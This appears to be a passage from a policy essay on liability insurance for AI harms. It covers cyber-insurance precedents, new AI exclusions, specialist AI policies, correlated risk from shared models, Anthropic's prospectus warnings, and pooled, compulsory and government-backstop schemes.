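Cyber-insurance, which pays for the costs of data breaches and computer attacks, is the closest existing test. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, claims that insurers' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity. It also claims that the market took about 20 years to mature without developing any way to verify what policyholders were doing. These claims are hard to reconcile, and research on the industry supports the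 second better than the first.

For *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance*, Talesh (2018) attended industry conferences, interviewed people who worked in cyber-insurance and read policies and training materials. Besides paying claims, insurers gave policyholders access to lawyers, technical investigators and advice on privacy law, and Talesh concluded that they were acting as "compliance managers". But Talesh did not measure whether policyholders had fewer breaches than other companies, and people who sell a service at a conference have reason to describe it favorably.

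Woods and Moore (2020) were more skeptical after reviewing the evidence for their paper *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* In theory, insurers could inspect companies, require precautions and charge less to those that took them, but Woods and Moore found that market conditions limited how much of this insurers did. A company that dislikes one insurer's requirements can buy from another that has fewer.

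Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined prices directly, using documents that insurers file with state regulators. Many insurers charged a simple flat rate, and others adjusted it for a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers considered specific security measures. The filings do not show how much discretion insurers used in individual cases, but a flat rate corresponds to the second and fifth rows of the table.

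*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why insurers often cannot learn from the breaches they pay for. After a breach, the insurer usually refers the company to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. People whose data the company lost may sue, so the lawyer wants to keep the investigators' findings out of court, and communications with a lawyer can be confidential. In more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, Schwarcz and colleagues heard that lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements and sometimes not to write a report.

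The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and its insurer cannot build up the data needed to price that risk. The interviews show that liability and insurance can work against each other, because the threat of lawsuits discourages people from recording the information insurers need, but they cannot establish how many later breaches this caused.

### Whether stricter terms reduced ransomware losses

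A better test came after 2020, when ransomware attacks made many cyber policies unprofitable. Insurers raised prices, lowered limits and began to require precautions, usually secure backups and multifactor authentication.

Claims then fell from about 66% of American cyber-insurance premiums in 2021 to about 45% in 2022, which looks like success. But premiums rose over the same year from about $4.8 billion to about $7.2 billion, according to figures collected by state insurance regulators:

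2021: 66% × $4.8 billion ≈ $3.2 billion

2022: 45% × $7.2 billion ≈ $3.2 billion

The calculation is rough because the percentages and premiums do not cover exactly the same insurers, but it suggests that insurers became profitable mainly by charging more. The new requirements may have kept losses from rising, or the criminals may have eased off for other reasons. According to the research firm Chainalysis, ransom payments worldwide fell by about 40% in 2022, when the war in Ukraine was disrupting some of the gangs. Payments then passed $1 billion in 2023, while most of the requirements were still in place.

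In a 2023 study, the insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had locked down their computers' settings were several times less likely to have an incident. Multifactor authentication, which insurers had pressed for especially hard, made much less difference. Companies that lock down their settings are probably careful in other ways too, so the study cannot show how many incidents the settings themselves prevented. Still, insurers began demanding precautions before they had good evidence of which ones worked, and they will probably do the same with AI.

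Schwarcz and Wolff drew a pessimistic lesson from this history in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). An AI insurer could avoid some of the trouble by paying claims only if the policyholder kept logs of the system's decisions and provided a written account of every accident. But unless the insurer persuaded competitors to require the same, it would lose customers to them.

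### Exclusions, silence and specialist policies

Until recently, most ordinary business policies covered AI accidents because they did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in earlier decades (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This coverage began to end in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms for American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

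Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three AI exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

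The dosing service runs on a rented language model, so the CG 40 47 exclusion would probably remove the company's general liability cover for patients' bleeding. The company might also have a policy for professional or technical errors, but such policies commonly exclude bodily injury and leave it to the general policy. The patients would then have no insurer to collect from. If they proved that the AI's advice caused the bleeding, they would also prove that the injury arose out of generative AI, which would support applying the exclusion.

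Some insurers want broader exclusions. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that W. R. Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims involving products that merely contain it. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim because the patient's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI played no part in the injury.

CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. But insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve. AIG told regulators it had no plans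 to apply its exclusions immediately, and an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed said it was too early to know what each insurer would do.

Most insurers still have policies that do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that the market was split, with no clear standard, and that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. A company may therefore have paid premiums for years without knowing whether its policy covers harm caused by AI.

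A smaller group of insurers offers AI cover explicitly. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offered AI cover, six were older types of policy that might cover AI without mentioning it, and six were exclusions. The insurers specialize in different risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered losses from models whose accuracy declines over time. Armilla covers false statements by AI systems, and Coalition helps with deepfake fraud. Leung and colleagues relied largely on public materials such as product pages, and they warn that a policy's wording may cover less than the advertising suggests.

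Some of these policies work much as Ben-Shahar and Logue would hope. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley, before covering applicants, asks them structured questions about how they manage AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI.

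But a customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of coverage from specialist insurers, according to CSIS. That would be enough to make the dosing company test its system, but too little to compensate its patients after a disaster. Many specialist policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the company closes and stops paying its premiums, a patient who sues a year later may find no insurance, unless someone bought an extension.

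Brokers, who earn money by arranging insurance, are trying to slow the adoption of AI exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few AI claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that in many accidents it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes.

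### What a shared model does to the price

A history of few claims does not reassure an insurer that fears receiving a thousand at once. Leung and colleagues think the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI is that many firms depend on the same few models. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb one very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

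Shared faults can raise premiums a lot even if the average loss stays the same. If an insurer covers 100 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, the fair premium is $100,000 per deployer. If faults are independent, a $50 million reserve is enough in more than 99.9% of years. Investors who put up that reserve might want an extra 8% a year for risking it, which adds $40,000 to each premium. If all 100 deployers rent the same model, the insurer could owe $1 billion in one year. The same 8% on a $1 billion reserve adds $800,000 to each premium.

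| | Average loss | Cost of the reserve | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| One shared model | $100,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 |

The real difference would be smaller, because a large insurer can hold one reserve against both AI failures and hurricanes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year. But a careful deployer would still pay mostly for the risk it shares with everyone else, which it cannot reduce by testing its own product. An insurer could encourage it to use a less common model by offering a lower premium, if the insurer knew which models its customers used, but CSIS says insurers generally do not.

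### What Anthropic told investors

The largest developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident, as reported in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also warned that even all insurers together might have too little money or expertise to insure against such an incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

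Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. The filing also describes losses that have already happened. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance coverage.

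For a company as large as Anthropic, insurance matters less than its own money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing about $131 billion on hand, more than 2,600 times the largest specialist policy. Anthropic could pay for the dosing company's worst accident a thousand times over. It is judgment-proof only against much larger disasters, and it says insurers may be unable to cover those.

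Victims may also have to share the firm's money with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose a developer with $131 billion failed after a disaster, owing victims $100 billion and computing suppliers $200 billion for broken contracts. If all were unsecured creditors of equal rank, each would get about 44 cents on the dollar, and the victims would be $56 billion short.

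### Better information for insurers

CSIS makes four proposals, three of them mainly to help private insurers price AI risk. The first is a national database of AI incidents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and modeled on the system American pilots use to report safety problems. CSIS considers it the cheapest of the four and believes the others depend on it. The second is a working group of state and federal officials that would meet before the current exclusions become standard. Under the third, governments would license independent organizations to check companies' AI systems against published standards, so that insurers do not have to rely on questionnaires.

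These proposals address what went wrong with cyber-insurance. But a database would help only if companies reported to it honestly, and their lawyers would have the same reasons for silence that Schwarcz and colleagues described. The proposals also would not make a judgment-proof company want insurance. CSIS's fourth proposal, a federal backstop for catastrophes, is one of several plans to cover losses that private insurers will not.

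### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every deployer of a risky AI system to carry insurance, as nearly every American state does for drivers. The deployer would pay the premium and pass on what it could to customers. If insurers charged according to risk, deployers would have a financial reason to test their systems.

Compulsory insurance would also close some businesses. The dosing service was worth $1.2 million a year before counting tests and injuries. A compulsory $25 million policy would bring those costs to $1.35 million, so the company would lose $150,000 a year and shut down. Closing is the right result in this case, because the service does more harm than good even with the tests. The requirement would take effect before an accident, as it did when Texas required oil producers to post bonds. But if insurers set premiums too high because they knew little about AI, good services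 would close as well.

Compulsory insurance works poorly when losses are correlated. If a shared fault hit a thousand deployers, their insurers would owe money at the same time, and some might fail. An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over its customer's right to sue the model provider, but the provider's contract may cap damages at a year's fees.

Trout would only require the developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophes, and would ban them from using a "pure captive", an insurer that the policyholder owns. Companies could satisfy a broader requirement with low limits by buying cheap policies for routine accidents or by using a pure captive. Trout's aim is to create one specialized insurer that the developers own together. Because it would have no competitors, a developer could not escape its demands by switching to a laxer insurer. It would also have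 few customers, so it could study each of them closely. But if it misjudged the risk, the mistake would affect the whole industry.

### The nuclear industry's pooled scheme

In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout took the American nuclear industry as the model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any harm beyond that.

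Trout would similarly make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, require them to insure, and bar victims from suing anyone else. In the nuclear scheme, the pooled contributions give each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings can affect the premiums that plants pay. Nuclear plants became safer over the following decades, but government regulation also became stricter, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to insurance. The pool has never been used, because insurers paid only about $71 million for Three Mile Island.

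The scheme handles one accident at one plant well, because the other owners can still pay. A similar scheme for AI would be weaker against a fault that several developers shared. There are also far fewer developers than reactors, and raising $16 billion from five of them would take $3.2 billion each, which the richest could afford but a newer company might not.

The limit works just like limited assets in Shavell's model, so developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above it. Making developers alone liable would also weaken deployers' financial reason to prevent harm. The dosing company's patients could collect from its model provider, but if the provider alone were liable even for the company's own mistakes, the company would save nothing by testing. Trout's proposal avoids most of these problems by applying only to catastrophes.

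### The state as last-resort insurer

Governments already share terrorism losses with private insurers. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed a law under which the government pays part of very large losses. Once a terrorist attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total, each insurer pays its own losses up to a fifth of its yearly premiums from the types of policy involved, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion. The government can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

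CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI catastrophes, introduced in stages, with private money used first, as in the nuclear scheme. A government can cope with correlated losses better than anyone else because it can borrow immediately and collect taxes over decades. If it covered everything above $200 million, the insurer with 100 customers on one model would need a reserve of $200 million instead of $1 billion, and the cost of the reserve would fall from $800,000 to $160,000 a policy.

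A government backstop leaves taxpayers bearing the risk, and deployers that share a model pay less than the cost this imposes on society. The terrorism law charges insurers nothing in advance for the government's backing. That does little harm to incentives because an office landlord can do little about terrorists, but AI companies choose their own models and tests. A backstop for AI should therefore charge a fee that rises with the risk and accounts for how many companies depend on the same model, though governments have no better data than insurers for setting the fee. Without such a law, taxpayers might still end up paying after a catastrophe, and companies that expected a rescue would have paid nothing for it.

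### Shared liability among developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer of one of the most advanced models caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers of such models would pay the rest, divided according to how risky each of them was. If a developer owed $200 billion and had only $100 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $100 billion. A competitor judged to account for a quarter of their combined risk would pay $25 billion.

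The main advantage of this rule is that the developers who would pay understand one another's methods better than an insurer or an official does, and they would have a reason to share safety research, agree on standards and report a reckless competitor. The rule would affect the reckless company itself less directly, because that company would still lose no more than its own assets. It would become more careful only if the others could put pressure on it, for example by refusing to sell it computing power or by asking a regulator to step in. They might also use that pressure to keep new competitors out, which is why governments are usually wary of letting rivals regulate each other.

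Developers could pay for a rival's isolated disaster, but perhaps not for one that damaged them all. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, customers and governments might turn against every advanced model, and the competitors' share prices would fall just when they had to pay. If the developers had all made the same mistake, each would already owe its own victims and have little left to pay anyone else's.
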